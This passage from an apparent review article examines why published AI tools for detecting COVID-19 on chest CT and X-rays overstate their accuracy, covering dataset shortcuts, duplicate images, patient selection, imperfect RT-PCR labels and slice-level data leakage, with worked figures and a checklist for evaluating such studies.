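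The best-documented age shortcut comes from X-rays. Many groups took their images of ordinary pneumonia from a public set of chest X-rays made at the Guangzhou Women and Children's Medical Center. *Explanatory Analysis and Rectification of the Pitfalls in COVID-19 Datasets* (Prajapati, Raj and colleagues, 2021) describes the set, which contains 5,856 images of patients between one and five years old. Roberts and colleagues found 16 papers that compared these images with those of COVID-19 patients, who were mostly adults, commonly without mentioning the children's ages. A small child's chest differs from an adult's in size and proportions, so a network can get nearly every case right by detecting which patients are children. The set also circulates under at least two names, Kermany and Mooney, which makes it easy to miss in a list of data sources.

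Renaming causes more trouble when several datasets are combined and released under a new name. Roberts and colleagues call the results "Frankenstein datasets". In one of their examples, the compiler merged several collections without noticing that one already contained another, so some images were included twice. A researcher who uses the merged dataset, or combines it with one of the datasets it was built from, may then train and test on the same images.

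Even a few duplicates can inflate a score considerably, because the network can get a test image right by having memorized a copy of it during training. If a researcher puts a random 80% of the images into the training set, and a test image has one other copy in the collection, that copy has an 80% chance of being in the training set. With two other copies, the chance that at least one is in the training set rises to 1 − 0.2² = 96%.

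CT datasets also contain near-duplicates that a search for identical files will not find. Technicians often compute images from the same raw measurements more than once, using different kernels, which are filters that make the picture smoother or sharper. The validation part of CT-RATE, a public collection of chest scans, holds 3,039 volumes from 1,304 patients. To prevent leakage, Chevli, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *Big, Bright, or Invisible*, kept one version of each scan. This left 1,564 volumes, so nearly half of the original volumes were extra versions of the same scans.

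### One CT dataset under four tests

Altaf and colleagues give the clearest example of how much the source of the images can matter. They retested the networks that Pham had trained on COVID-CT, using a version of the dataset with 349 positive and 397 negative images. Pham had split these images at random into 80% for training and 20% for validation, and repeated this five times. His best network, DenseNet-201, had an average accuracy of 96.2%.

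Altaf and colleagues copied Pham's settings and changed only the split. They sorted the images of each class by file name, held out the first fifth and trained on the rest, then repeated this with each of the other fifths. DenseNet-201's accuracy fell to 75.9%, and all 14 networks lost between 14 and 26 percentage points. For comparison, calling every image negative would give an accuracy of 53%.

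Images from the same source have similar file names in this dataset, so splitting it in file-name order keeps most images from each source in the same set. A random split spreads them across both sets.

To show what the networks could have been matching, Altaf and colleagues gave a person without medical training some test images and the whole training set with the labels removed. The participant, who did not know that the pictures were CT scans, was asked to find the training images that looked most like each test image. In the examples that Altaf and colleagues show, all the matches belonged to the correct class. The matched images shared contrast, cropping or slice level, none of which is a sign of COVID-19. The demonstration establishes that the resemblance is visible to the naked eye, but it used one person and selected examples, so it does not provide an accuracy figure to compare with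 a network's.

Two further tests fell between the extremes. In the first, a non-expert sorted the images into groups of lookalikes, and Altaf and colleagues took each test image from a different group, so every test image had a lookalike in the training set. In the second, only half of the test images had a lookalike there, because the other half consisted of whole groups kept out of training. Each test set contained a tenth of the data, about 75 images, so a single image changed the accuracy by more than a percentage point.

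| How the test images were chosen | DenseNet-201 | Range over 14 networks |
|---|---|---|
| At random (Pham) | 96.2% | 87.5–96.2% |
| Every test image has a lookalike in training | 93.3% | 84.4–94.7% |
| Half of the test images have one | 82.7% | 74.2–82.7% |
| In file-name order | 75.9% | 68.0–75.9% |

The accuracies are fairly consistent with each other. If DenseNet-201 scores 93.3% on images with a lookalike and x% on images without one, it should score (93.3 + x)/2% on a test set with equal numbers of each. Setting this equal to 82.7% makes x about 72, close to the 75.9% from the file-name split. The calculation assumes that images with a lookalike were equally easy in both tests, which is only roughly true with so few of them.

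Altaf and colleagues also reversed Pham's conclusion that augmentation with shifted, flipped and rescaled copies made the networks worse. With the file-name split, augmentation improved 11 of the 14 networks, though some only slightly. One plausible reason is that shifting and rescaling disturb the traces of an image's source, which would lower a network's accuracy if recognizing the source helps on the test, but raise it otherwise.

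### Whether file-name order is too harsh

The lower figure is arguably too pessimistic for a hospital that trains a model on its own scans. The hospital will go on using the same scanners, so new images will resemble the old ones. Withholding every familiar-looking image would test the model on a task it will never have to do there. Altaf and colleagues accept this, and offer the 93.3% scenario as an optimistic upper limit for a model trained and used in one place.

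Splitting by source can also make a network's score too low. In a collection of only 746 images, removing a source takes away much of the variety the network could have learned from. A shortcut learned from the remaining sources may then mislead the network on the removed one, so that it scores lower than it could have from the visible signs of disease. Scores also varied between folds, with a standard deviation of 8.5 percentage points for DenseNet-201.

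The test may be too easy in other respects. A group of similar images can be split between two folds. More importantly, the positives in every fold still come from preprints and the negatives mostly come from elsewhere, so a network that detects some property common to preprint figures would keep its advantage however the files were sorted.

The fall of 20 points does not measure the effect of image source alone, because the random split also divided images of the same patient, which usually share a source, between the training and test sets. The file-name result is the better guide to how the network would do on images from new sources, and 93% is the better guess for images from the same sources. Neither figure estimates how well the network recognises COVID-19, because the dataset gives no way of separating the disease from the source.

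### Experiments with chest X-rays

Sorting files shows that lookalikes raise the score, but a more direct test is to remove the disease from the images and see how much of the score remains. Maguolo and Nanni (2020) did this in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, using chest X-rays from four public datasets, one of COVID-19 cases and three of other patients. They resized each image so that its shorter side was 360 pixels, then covered the centre with a 300-by-300-pixel black square, which hid most of the lungs. They then trained AlexNet, an older network, to identify which dataset each image came from using the part still visible.

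The AUC was between 0.92 and 0.999 for every pair of datasets. Evening out the contrast and cropping the images to similar proportions, both standard remedies, barely helped. Most studies at the time took all their COVID-19 X-rays from one of these four datasets and their controls from others, so a network could have done well in those studies by using the image borders.

Maguolo and Nanni next tried a fairer test. With the lungs still hidden, they trained the network to separate COVID-19 images from two of the other datasets, then tested it on the third and on COVID-19 images it had not seen. They also kept images uploaded by the same doctor together as far as the records allowed. Because the lungs were hidden, a fair test should have given an AUC near 0.5. The AUCs were 0.68, 0.62 and 0.36, depending on which dataset was left out of training. The 0.36 came from the children's X-rays, which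 looked so unlike the other negative images that the network tended to classify them as COVID-19. A model that relies on a shortcut can therefore do worse than guessing when the source of the images changes.

The same paper describes an X-ray study by Castiglioni and colleagues, who collected their own images instead of merging public ones. Their AUC was 0.80, well below what was typical at the time. Differences in the patients could explain some of the gap, but the AUC should also be lower when a model can't infer the diagnosis from an image's source.

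The University of Washington team, led by Alex DeGrave and Joseph Janizek, trained networks on a collection of X-rays assembled the way the published studies had assembled theirs. The networks did well on held-back images from that collection and much worse on images from outside it. The team traced the networks' answers partly to shortcuts such as text markers and patient positioning. They then trained on a second dataset whose images all came from a single region, which they had presumed would be less prone to the problem. Accuracy dropped again on outside images, so taking both classes from the same region is not enough to prevent the problem.

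These figures belong to X-rays, which have different borders and markings from CT slices, and cannot be carried over to CT. The methods can.

### Traces of the scanner in large pretrained models

Since 2020 many researchers have stopped training a network for each disease. Instead they use a foundation model, a large network that others have trained on a broad collection of images, and leave its weights unchanged. The model turns each scan into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the researchers fit a small classifier to those numbers. If the embedding contains information about the scanner or the hospital, the classifier can use it as a shortcut.

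There are good reasons to think that image models' embeddings often hold information about the scanner, although the evidence is less direct for large CT models than for models of other kinds of image. *Learning Robust Visual Features in Computed Tomography Enables Efficient Transfer Learning* (2026) reports that all the CT models it compared performed near chance at retrieving matching scans by their embeddings. The paper attributes this to the manufacturer, scan settings and kernel, which can dominate the embedding so that the nearest scans share a machine instead of a diagnosis. This explanation is plausible, but the retrieval result doesn't measure how much scanner information the embeddings hold.

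*Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) compared which chest X-rays different models treat as similar. Agreement between models depended more on the source dataset and the angle of the X-ray than on what was wrong with the patient.

Direct tests use a probe, a simple classifier trained to identify one fact about a scan, such as the kernel, from its embedding. In *Disentanglement of Biological and Technical Factors via Latent Space Rotation*, Pan, Seeböck and colleagues (2025) tested a small network trained on tiny patches of lung CT, using scans that the same machine had processed with both a soft and a hard kernel. A probe given the whole embedding of 512 numbers identified the kernel 61% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. After Pan and colleagues isolated the directions in which the two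 versions differed, the probe was right 92% of the time.

The second result is a reason to be careful with the first. Pan and colleagues obtained the isolated part from the whole embedding by a linear projection, so any linear rule that works on the part has an equivalent that works on the whole, which the weaker probe failed to find. A probe's failure to detect the scanner therefore does not show that the information is absent.

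A successful probe can also mislead. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026), a study of brain MRI, argues for running the same probe on an untrained copy of the model and on the raw image. As the title indicates, the site can be identified before pretraining, so a good probe score does not prove that the model learned this information during pretraining. The site label in that study also reflects which people each centre recruited, so some of what a probe detects may be real differences between patients.

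For someone building a diagnostic model, whether the information is available matters more than how it got in. Chevli and colleagues did not test for scanner identity in their comparison of ten CT models, but they found that the embeddings reliably indicated devices such as pacemakers and gave almost no indication of small hazy nodules. If patients in one class more often have tubes or implants, a classifier may find those easier to use than the lesions. Starting from a large pretrained model does not remove this risk when the dataset is badly assembled.

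### What heat maps can and cannot show

Many researchers try to rule out shortcuts with a heat map, or saliency map, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Roberts and colleagues recommend such maps as an aid to doctors. The maps are good at exposing shortcuts in a particular part of the image. In the University of Washington study, they highlighted the letters that mark left and right, the corners of the image and the diaphragm, sometimes as well as the lungs and sometimes instead of them.

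These maps are much weaker as proof that a model is sound. Compression, blur and the choice of kernel affect every pixel, including those inside the lungs, so a network that relies on them can produce a map centred on the lungs, just as a network that had found pneumonia would. An author can also choose three reassuring maps to print out of hundreds. Janizek observed that a model may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays, with problems becoming clear only over many.

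It is also uncertain how faithfully a map describes the network. In *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons*, Poudel and Veksler (2026) trained three networks on a public set of lung cancer CT images and used a method called LIME to map which image regions influenced each network's predictions. LIME hides different combinations of regions, 1,000 per image in this study, and estimates each region's influence from the changes in output. The networks' predictions were almost identical, with correlations of at least 0.99, but the correlations between their maps were only 0.22 to 0.25.

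Poudel and Veksler conclude that the networks reached the same answers by using different parts of the images. But LIME's maps may be unstable, in which case two runs on the same network might also disagree. These two possibilities are hard to distinguish with only one explanation method. Poudel and Veksler also report that when a network was wrong, the areas highlighted on its map were mostly outside the lungs. The test set was only about a tenth of the 1,190 scans, so the networks made few mistakes, and this pattern needs to be confirmed with more examples.

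### A procedure for checking the images

Researchers can do all five checks below on their own study. A reader or reviewer can do the first from the paper and its references, and can ask the researchers for the results of the others.

1. Trace each class to its origin. For every group of images, write down the hospital or website, the dates, the file format and any earlier dataset it passed through, and follow composite datasets back to their components. The origins of COVID-CT are set out in its own paper, yet its table of negative training images lists 17, 55, 55 and 2 patients from the four sources and gives the total as 55. If the positive and negative images have no source in common, no later step can fully repair the study, and the most useful response is to find new controls from the hospitals that supplied the cases.

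2. Search for duplicates before splitting the data. Comparing file fingerprints finds exact copies. Resized or recompressed copies need a comparison of the pictures themselves, for example by shrinking them all to a few hundred pixels and listing the closest pairs for someone to inspect. For CT volumes, keep one reconstruction per scan, as Chevli and colleagues did.

3. Compare age, sex and scanner between the classes. A table is the minimum. A stricter check is to fit a simple model to those three facts alone, without any image, and report its AUC next to the network's. If the simple model reaches 0.9, an imaging result of 0.95 is not impressive. Missing records are a warning in themselves: Yang and colleagues had the age of 169 of their 216 COVID-19 patients and the sex of only 137.

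4. Train the same network on images without lungs. Cover the lungs in every slice with a block of one fixed shape, because a mask that follows the outline of each patient's lungs would reveal their size and form. The AUC should be close to 0.5. A higher value is not always due to the source, since very ill patients may have tubes or swollen tissue outside the lungs, but it shows how much of the score is available without the organ that the diagnosis depends on. A related test, designed by Prajapati and colleagues for X-rays, takes only images with the same label, such as "normal", from two datasets and trains a classifier to separate them. High accuracy means that something other than the label distinguishes the sources.

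5. Run the finished model on scans from before the disease existed. Roberts and colleagues recommend this for any model said to detect features specific to COVID-19. Every positive result on a scan from 2018 is a false alarm, with no need for a laboratory test to confirm it. The old scans should include patients with other kinds of pneumonia, and they should come from the hospitals and scanners that supplied the COVID-19 cases. A network that has learned to recognise those hospitals will then call many of the old scans positive, whereas on old scans from the hospitals that supplied the controls it would pass the test for the wrong reason.

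## Checking which patients were studied and how disease was confirmed

A study's reported accuracy depends on which patients the researchers chose and how they decided who had the disease. It can therefore be far from what a doctor would see in practice, even if all the scans came from one hospital and one machine.

### Why the same model scores differently on different patients

In a consecutive study, researchers give both the scan and the reference standard to everyone who arrives with suspected disease over some period. In a case-control study, they gather patients with confirmed disease from one place and people without the disease from another. Case-control studies tend to recruit what *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* calls "the sickest of the sick" and the "healthiest of the healthy", but doctors mostly need help with the patients in between.

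In a made-up example, a model gives a positive result for 98% of patients with severe COVID-19, 60% of those with mild COVID-19, 35% of those with another pneumonia and 2% of people with clear lungs. If mild cases make up a share m of the infected patients, and other pneumonias a share q of the uninfected ones, then

sensitivity = 0.98(1 − m) + 0.60m

specificity = 1 − 0.02(1 − q) − 0.35q.

| Patients in the study | m | q | Sensitivity | Specificity |
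|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe confirmed cases and healthy volunteers | 0% | 0% | 98% | 98% |
| Consecutive emergency patients with suspected COVID-19 | 50% | 60% | 79% | 78% |
| Patients on a pneumonia ward | 20% | 100% | 90% | 65% |
| People with slight symptoms or none | 90% | 10% | 64% | 95% |

The model is identical in all four rows.

Radiologists' results vary in the same way. In a prospective Dutch study, *CT in relation to RT-PCR in diagnosing COVID-19 in The Netherlands*, radiologists found 74 of 83 infected patients (89%), but only 10 of the 16 who were least ill. Sixteen patients are too few for a precise figure, but a much larger review also found lower sensitivity in people without symptoms. *Thoracic imaging tests for the diagnosis of COVID-19* (2022), from the medical-review organisation Cochrane, gives CT a pooled sensitivity of 87% in people with suspected COVID-19 and 56%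 in people without symptoms. Specificity was higher in those without symptoms (91%, compared with 78%), probably because few of the uninfected people in that group had any other lung disease.

*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites an analysis by Lijmer and colleagues of 184 studies, in which case-control designs overstated the diagnostic odds ratio threefold. This ratio is the odds of a positive result in patients with the disease divided by the odds in those without it. The corresponding inflation in sensitivity and specificity can be much smaller. For example, a test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a ratio of 16, and tripling that to 48 corresponds to about 87% for both.

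The effect of including controls who were not suspected of having the disease also depends on the test. In *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, a meta-analysis of a test for bacterial DNA, leaving out four studies with such controls made little difference, and the remaining five gave a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%. Other back diseases do not put tuberculosis DNA in a sample, whereas many lung diseases cause ground-glass opacity.

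### How AI tools perform with harder controls

*Commercial AI solutions in detecting COVID-19 pneumonia in chest CT* (Jungmann, Müller and colleagues, 2021) tested four companies' tools, all still in development, on 500 scans from two German hospitals. Fifty patients had COVID-19 confirmed by RT-PCR. The other 450 scans dated from 2018, before the disease existed, and 102 of them showed ground-glass opacity. Readers can use the published counts to calculate specificity separately for controls with and without this opacity.

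| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity, controls without ground-glass opacity | Specificity, controls with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool 1 | 96% | 76% | 15% |
| Tool 2 (scans without contrast dye only) | 77% | 27% | 39% |
| Tool 3 | 62% | 90% | 46% |
| Tool 4 | 85% | 62% | 53% |
| Radiologist 1 | 92% | 98% | 52% |
| Radiologist 2 | 79% | 99% | 67% |

Three of the four tools did worse on the harder controls, and the first gave false alarms for 86 of 101 controls. The radiologists' specificity also fell sharply, so a drop like this doesn't show that a network has learned a shortcut.

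Jungmann and colleagues made the infected group slightly easier to identify too. They left out two infected patients whose scans showed no relevant changes and analysed the other 48. If those two had been included and the first tool had missed them, its sensitivity would have been 92% instead of 96%.

Giordano, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Radiation-Induced Pneumonitis in the Era of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, tested a single tool at a hospital in Rome on 34 patients with COVID-19 pneumonia. Its AUC was 0.99 against 30 patients without pneumonia, but 0.72 against 36 whose lungs were inflamed after radiotherapy. Against both groups together it was 0.85. The AUC for a mixed control group is the average of the separate AUCs, weighted by the number of controls in each group:

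(30 × 0.99 + 36 × 0.72) / 66 = 0.84,

which matches the reported value apart from a small difference due to rounding and curve fitting. By changing the proportions of the two groups, a researcher could get almost any AUC between 0.72 and 0.99 from the same tool.

Patient selection is another problem with the 0.99. Giordano and colleagues accepted COVID-19 patients only if their CT was positive, and pneumonia-free controls only if their CT was negative. They had therefore already sorted the patients by scan appearance, which the tool was supposed to assess. Sixteen of the 30 controls had no RT-PCR result, so some may have been infected without visible pneumonia.

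Researchers sometimes leave out difficult controls even when they have them. *Deep learning representations to support COVID-19 diagnosis on CT slices* (Ruano, Arcila and colleagues, 2022) used a public Brazilian dataset with 80 COVID-19 patients, 50 uninfected people and 80 patients with other lung diseases. The study excluded the last group and reported 92% accuracy on the rest. That figure doesn't show whether the network can distinguish COVID-19 from another pneumonia.

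Results on consecutive patients are less impressive. *Study of Thoracic CT in COVID-19* (2021) covered patients who came to the emergency departments of 20 French university hospitals in March and April 2020 and had both a CT and an RT-PCR test for suspected COVID-19. *An Ensemble Deep Learning Approach for COVID-19 Severity Prediction Using Chest CT* (2023) describes a network that detected the disease in these data with an AUC of 0.78, far below the values above 0.99 in some of the 2020 papers. Its developers were mainly trying to predict severity, so a network built for diagnosis might do better.

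### When the laboratory test is wrong

Most studies used RT-PCR to determine who had the disease. RT-PCR rarely gives a false positive, but it misses some infections. *Thoracic imaging tests for the diagnosis of COVID-19* (Salameh, Leeflang and colleagues, 2020), the first version of the Cochrane review, put its sensitivity at 71% to 98%. Early reports cited in the *Radiological Society of North America Expert Consensus Document on Reporting Chest CT* put it at 42% to 71%, and a patient who first tested negative could take up to four days to test positive.

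These misses make correct CT readings look like false alarms. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reported on a French survey that included 103 patients with a positive CT and a negative first swab. On repeat testing, 90% were positive.

Suppose 500 of 1,000 patients with a suspected infection are infected, and RT-PCR detects 400 of them with no false positives. The researchers label 400 patients positive and 600 negative. The table compares a perfect model with one that makes exactly the same mistakes as RT-PCR.

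| | Perfect model | Model that copies RT-PCR |
|---|---|---|
| True sensitivity | 100% | 80% |
| True specificity | 100% | 100% |
| Measured sensitivity | 100% | 100% |
| Measured specificity | 83% | 100% |

The perfect model appears to have 100 false positives, which are the infections that the swab missed. Its measured specificity is 500 out of 600, while the worse model gets a perfect score. In general, if a share π of patients is infected and RT-PCR has a sensitivity of s, the measured specificity of a perfect model is

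(1 − π) / (1 − πs).

With 10% infected instead of 50%, it would be 98%.

Researchers therefore cannot show that a model is better than RT-PCR by measuring how well the two agree. RT-PCR agrees perfectly with itself, so a model can at best equal it on this measure.

An imperfect label can also make a model look better than it is. In the same example, suppose a model detects 360 of the 400 infections that the swab found and 40 of the 100 that it missed. The model's true sensitivity is 80%, but it is measured as 90% because the 60 infections that both the swab and the model missed count as correct negatives. This happens when the swab and the scan tend to miss the same patients, such as those with very mild disease.

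Both kinds of error occurred in *Ruling out COVID-19 by chest CT at emergency admission when prevalence is low*, a prospective study of 165 emergency patients. Measured against RT-PCR alone, CT found all five infected patients and had a specificity of 91%. When the researchers also counted patients with antibodies to the virus as infected, the number of infections rose to 13. This change reclassified six false positives as true positives and two true negatives as false negatives, so sensitivity fell to 85% and specificity rose to 95%. Antibodies can remain from an earlier infection, so the broader standard may also misclassify some patients.

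AuntMinnie's *CO-RADS system helps clinicians assess COVID-19* gives figures that show the same shift. CO-RADS is a five-point scale on which radiologists rate how likely a scan is to show COVID-19. Scores of 4 or 5 had 86% sensitivity and 81% specificity against RT-PCR, but 77% sensitivity and 90% specificity against the doctors' clinical diagnosis.

*The sensitivity and specificity of chest CT in the diagnosis of COVID-19* illustrates the problem by treating CT as the truth and RT-PCR as the test. In the Wuhan series described earlier, 580 patients were positive on both tests, 308 on CT alone, 21 on RT-PCR alone and 105 on neither. Against RT-PCR, CT had a specificity of only 25%. With CT as the truth, RT-PCR has a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 83%, so either test can look poor on the same data when the other is taken as the truth.

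To compare the model fairly with the first swab, researchers need to score both against a third source of evidence, such as repeat swabs, antibody tests or the patient's later course. The French survey came close by using the diagnosis at discharge. CT had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 91%, compared with 87% and 99% for RT-PCR. The doctors probably knew both results when they made the diagnosis, which would make both tests look more accurate than they are.

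The timing of the tests adds further errors. A swab can turn positive before the lungs show any change, or several days after typical signs of the disease appear on CT. Tests done a week apart may reflect different stages of the illness, so they can disagree even if both were correct on the day.

### Labels taken from the scans themselves

Some researchers avoided the problems of RT-PCR by letting radiologists decide from the CT who had the disease. This makes the evaluation circular, because the model is scored on its agreement with a reading of the same images.

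Chen and colleagues tested their model on 27 consecutive patients and reported a sensitivity of 100%. They counted a patient as positive if a radiologist diagnosed viral pneumonia from the scan and two colleagues approved the diagnosis. Only eight of the 16 positive patients had confirmed COVID-19. The other eight were outpatients whose laboratory results were difficult to follow up. The model flagged every scan that the radiologists flagged, but this is weak evidence of its sensitivity for COVID-19, because an infected patient whose lungs looked normal would have counted as a correct negative if the model also called the scan negative.

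A less obvious version, called incorporation bias, occurs when the CT is part of the evidence for the final diagnosis. The Cochrane reviewers found one such study among the 51 in the third version of their review and excluded such studies from the fourth.

Hand-picked slices cause a related problem. For the Brazilian dataset, Ruano and colleagues used one slice per patient, the "most relevant" one according to a radiologist. They acknowledged that RT-PCR labels contain errors, but argued that choosing slices by their visible findings reduced the resulting bias. This seems doubtful, because the choice of slice doesn't change the label. A patient with a false-negative swab is still labelled as not having COVID-19, and choosing that patient's most abnormal slice gives the network an especially misleading example.

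Picking slices also makes the task easier than it would be in a clinic, where either a radiologist must find the lesion first or the network must classify every slice. If the network gives a false alarm on 1% of normal slices, and a patient counts as positive when any slice does, then with 100 slices and independent errors, 63% of healthy patients would get a false alarm (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Errors on neighbouring slices are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but it cannot be calculated from accuracy on selected slices.

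### How accurately radiologists read the scans

Radiologists' accuracy is a useful benchmark for the networks, but early studies of it had many of the same faults. In *Suboptimal Quality and High Risk of Bias in Diagnostic Test Accuracy Studies*, Suchá, van Hamersvelt and colleagues (2020) searched on 26 April 2020 for studies of hospital patients with suspected disease. They found 13, of which 12 were on CT. CT sensitivity ranged from 57% to 97% and specificity from 37% to 94%. On average, the studies reported only 35% of the items on STARD, a checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy. None had a low risk of bias in all four areas rated, and ten had a high risk in more than one.

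The Cochrane reviewers updated their estimates three times. *Cochrane ‘living’ systematic review on diagnostic accuracy of imaging for COVID-19* (Islam, 2022), a thesis by a lead investigator on the later versions, gives the CT results for suspected patients from all four versions.

| Version (search date) | Change in the inclusion rules | CT studies | Sensitivity | Specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
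| 1 (May 2020) | Confirmed and suspected patients, analysed separately | 13 | 86.2% | 18.1% (4–56%) |
| 2 (June 2020) | Dropped studies of confirmed cases only | 31 | 89.9% | 61.1% (42–77%) |
| 3 (September 2020) | Dropped case-control studies and those that never classified scans as positive or negative for COVID-19 | 41 | 87.9% | 80.0% (75–84%) |
| 4 (February 2021) | Kept the exclusion of case-control studies | 69 | 86.9% | 78.3% (74–82%) |

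Version 1 also included 65 CT studies of patients who already had a confirmed diagnosis. Pooled sensitivity in these studies was 93.1%, about seven percentage points higher than in patients with suspected disease.

The reviewers removed papers that only listed abnormalities without deciding whether each scan showed COVID-19, which helps explain why specificity rose from 18% to 80%. When any abnormality counts as a positive result, specificity is bound to be poor. In *The role of CT imaging for management of COVID-19 in epidemic area*, for instance, radiologists counted every scan compatible with viral pneumonia as positive. These scans came from all 144 patients with a positive RT-PCR result and 69 of the 96 with a negative one, giving a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 28%. The reviewers also removed case-control studies, which on its own should lower specificity, because healthy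 controls are easy to identify as disease-free.

*The Many Faces of COVID-19 at a Glance* (Al Khalil, Absi and colleagues, 2021), written partly by members of the Cochrane team, suggests that scoring systems such as CO-RADS and better studies later in the pandemic explain the increase. The evidence on scoring systems is mixed. In version 3, studies that used one were no more specific than those that relied on a radiologist's impression, although Islam notes that radiologists may have had a scale in mind without saying so. Specificity also rose with publication date among the 41 CT studies in that version, which is consistent with radiologists learning what the disease looked like. Only four of the version's 51 studies had been in the review since the first version, so it is difficult to separate the effects of new rules, new studies and more experienced readers.

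The later estimates are more precise but still uncertain. Of the 98 studies of all types of imaging in version 4, 52 had a high or unclear risk of bias in how they selected participants, and 64 had one in their reference standard. Islam also doubts some claims of "consecutive" recruitment. Many papers do not report whether every patient with suspected disease had a CT or only those with severe symptoms. If doctors scanned only the sicker patients, a study would overstate sensitivity even if it included every scan.

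The French emergency study reported similar results, with a sensitivity and specificity of about 80% each in 10,735 patients. Its radiologists missed one in five patients with a positive swab, some of whom probably had no visible pneumonia. A network can find those patients only if their scans contain traces of infection that radiologists cannot see. When a paper reports a sensitivity close to 100%, a more likely explanation is that its researchers chose infected patients whose scans were already abnormal.

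### What a case-control study can support

Case-control studies are quick and cheap, and sometimes no other design is practical. In an abstract in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues describe choosing this design to study hearing tests at school entry. Hearing loss was so rare that a consecutive study would have had to test a very large number of children to find enough cases. They accept a case-control study as the main design only for a first evaluation of a test.

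*Protocol for a case–control diagnostic accuracy study to develop diagnostic criteria for psoriasis in children* defends its design on similar grounds. The researchers expected to overestimate accuracy and planned to leave the real test to later studies of children with suspected psoriasis. In early 2020, a hospital with a few dozen COVID-19 scans could reasonably have done the same.

A poor result in a case-control study can justify stopping a project, because a network that can't separate severe pneumonia from healthy lungs is unlikely to classify harder cases correctly. If both groups come from the same hospitals and scanners, a good result is evidence that the images contain some usable information about the disease. It does not establish the sensitivity or specificity that a clinic should expect, or that the network can replace a radiologist or a swab test.

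The nested case-control design keeps much of the saving and avoids most of the problem. Researchers first define a complete group of suspected patients who all had the reference standard, then draw cases and controls at random from it. The controls are then people whom a doctor suspected of having the disease. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* points out that taking cases and controls from routine records doesn't achieve this, because doctors order the reference test selectively and the number of patients originally suspected is unknown. Without that number, researchers also can't calculate how likely a patient with a positive result is to have the disease.

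### What to ask for

The paper should begin by stating the model's intended use, including which patients will have the scan, at what point in their care, and what the doctor will do differently after seeing the result. A model meant to sort emergency patients while they wait for a swab result should be tested on such patients, including those with heart failure or another pneumonia. The test should include people with healthy lungs only in the proportion in which they occur among those patients. The paper should also report accuracy separately for mild and severe disease and for each main alternative diagnosis, so that another hospital can estimate the model's accuracy for its own mix of patients.

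The recruitment rule should be specific enough for someone else to apply. "Consecutive patients" is too vague unless the paper gives the dates, the symptoms that led to a scan and the number of suspected patients who were never scanned. A flow diagram should account for everyone from first suspicion to final analysis, including patients with poor images, missing swabs or scans the software could not process.

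*Diagnostic performance of chest CT in screening patients with suspected COVID-19 infection* in a Western population shows that a paper can report these details briefly. It describes 60 consecutive patients and explains why four were excluded: three had no initial RT-PCR test, and one had no repeat test despite continued suspicion. The CT and swab were zero to four days apart, with a median of zero. The median time since symptoms began was seven days, but this was reported for only 18 of the 28 infected patients.

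Finally, the label must be independent of the model's input. Whoever decides whether a patient was infected should not use the CT or the model's output, and whoever selects or crops the images should not know the diagnosis. For COVID-19, the paper should also report how many patients with a negative first swab had a second one. If few did, a reader can recalculate the results under different assumptions about how many infections the first swab missed.

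## Checking how the data were split for training and testing

Even with suitable patients and correct labels, a study can report far too high an accuracy if some test images show people whose other images the network has trained on. This is a common form of data leakage, which occurs when information about the test data reaches a model during its development. The usual cause in CT studies is a slice-level split, in which researchers pool the slices of all patients and divide them at random between the training and test sets. A patient-level split avoids this by keeping all of a patient's images in the same set.

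### Why a slice-level split rewards recognising the patient

If a scan's slices are 1 millimetre apart, a patch of pneumonia 2 centimetres across appears in about 20 consecutive slices. The ribs, heart and blood vessels also change gradually between slices, and the scanner settings and the patient's position stay the same. As with duplicate images, if a random split puts 80% of the slices in the training set, most test slices have a 96% chance of having at least one immediate neighbour there. Anatomy also differs enough between people that *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) compares the patterns in a 3D scan to a biometric signature.

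Suppose a dataset holds 100 slices from each of ten patients, five with COVID-19 and five without. A simple program with no information about what the disease looks like labels each test slice by copying the label of the most similar training slice.

A slice-level split puts about 80 of each patient's slices in the training set and 20 in the test set. The training slice most similar to a test slice nearly always comes from the same patient and has the same diagnosis, so the program scores close to 100%.

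With a patient-level split, eight patients are in the training set and two, one from each group, are in the test set. The closest match to a test slice then comes from a different person. If the resemblance has nothing to do with the disease, the copied label is right half the time on average. A single split can give a very different result, because all the slices of a test patient may match the same training patient. The program then has a one-in-four chance of scoring 100% and the same chance of scoring zero.

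Real networks can do much the same as this program. Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, used magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of 200 people, half of them with Alzheimer's disease. In one experiment they replaced each person's diagnosis with a random one and gave that label to all of the person's slices. Three networks scored 94% to 96% on these labels with a slice-level split, and 49% to 53% with a patient-level split. The networks could only have reached the higher scores by recognising something that slices of the same person have in common.

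A rough formula describes the effect. Suppose a network recognises the patient in a share r of the test slices and classifies all of these correctly, while its accuracy on the other slices is a, the same as on new patients. Then

measured accuracy = r + (1 − r)a,

which is r(1 − a) too high. A network with a true accuracy of 60% will score 99% if it recognises the patient in 97.5% of the test slices.

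### The same networks under both splits

Parsarad, Saeedizadeh and colleagues (2023) report the most direct test on COVID-19 scans in *Biased Deep Learning Methods in Detection of COVID-19 Using CT Images*. Their dataset, from a radiology centre in Isfahan, Iran, contains 43,399 slices from 178 people with COVID-19 and 39,767 slices from 156 healthy controls. They assigned the COVID-19 label if either lung showed ground-glass opacity. They tested nine networks with both kinds of split. Seven were existing designs, and two were small networks of their own, M1 with three convolutional layers and M2 with five.

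| Network | Accuracy, slice-level split | Accuracy, patient-level split |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-Net | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| M1 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| M2 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| NASNet-based COVID network | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| VGG16 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
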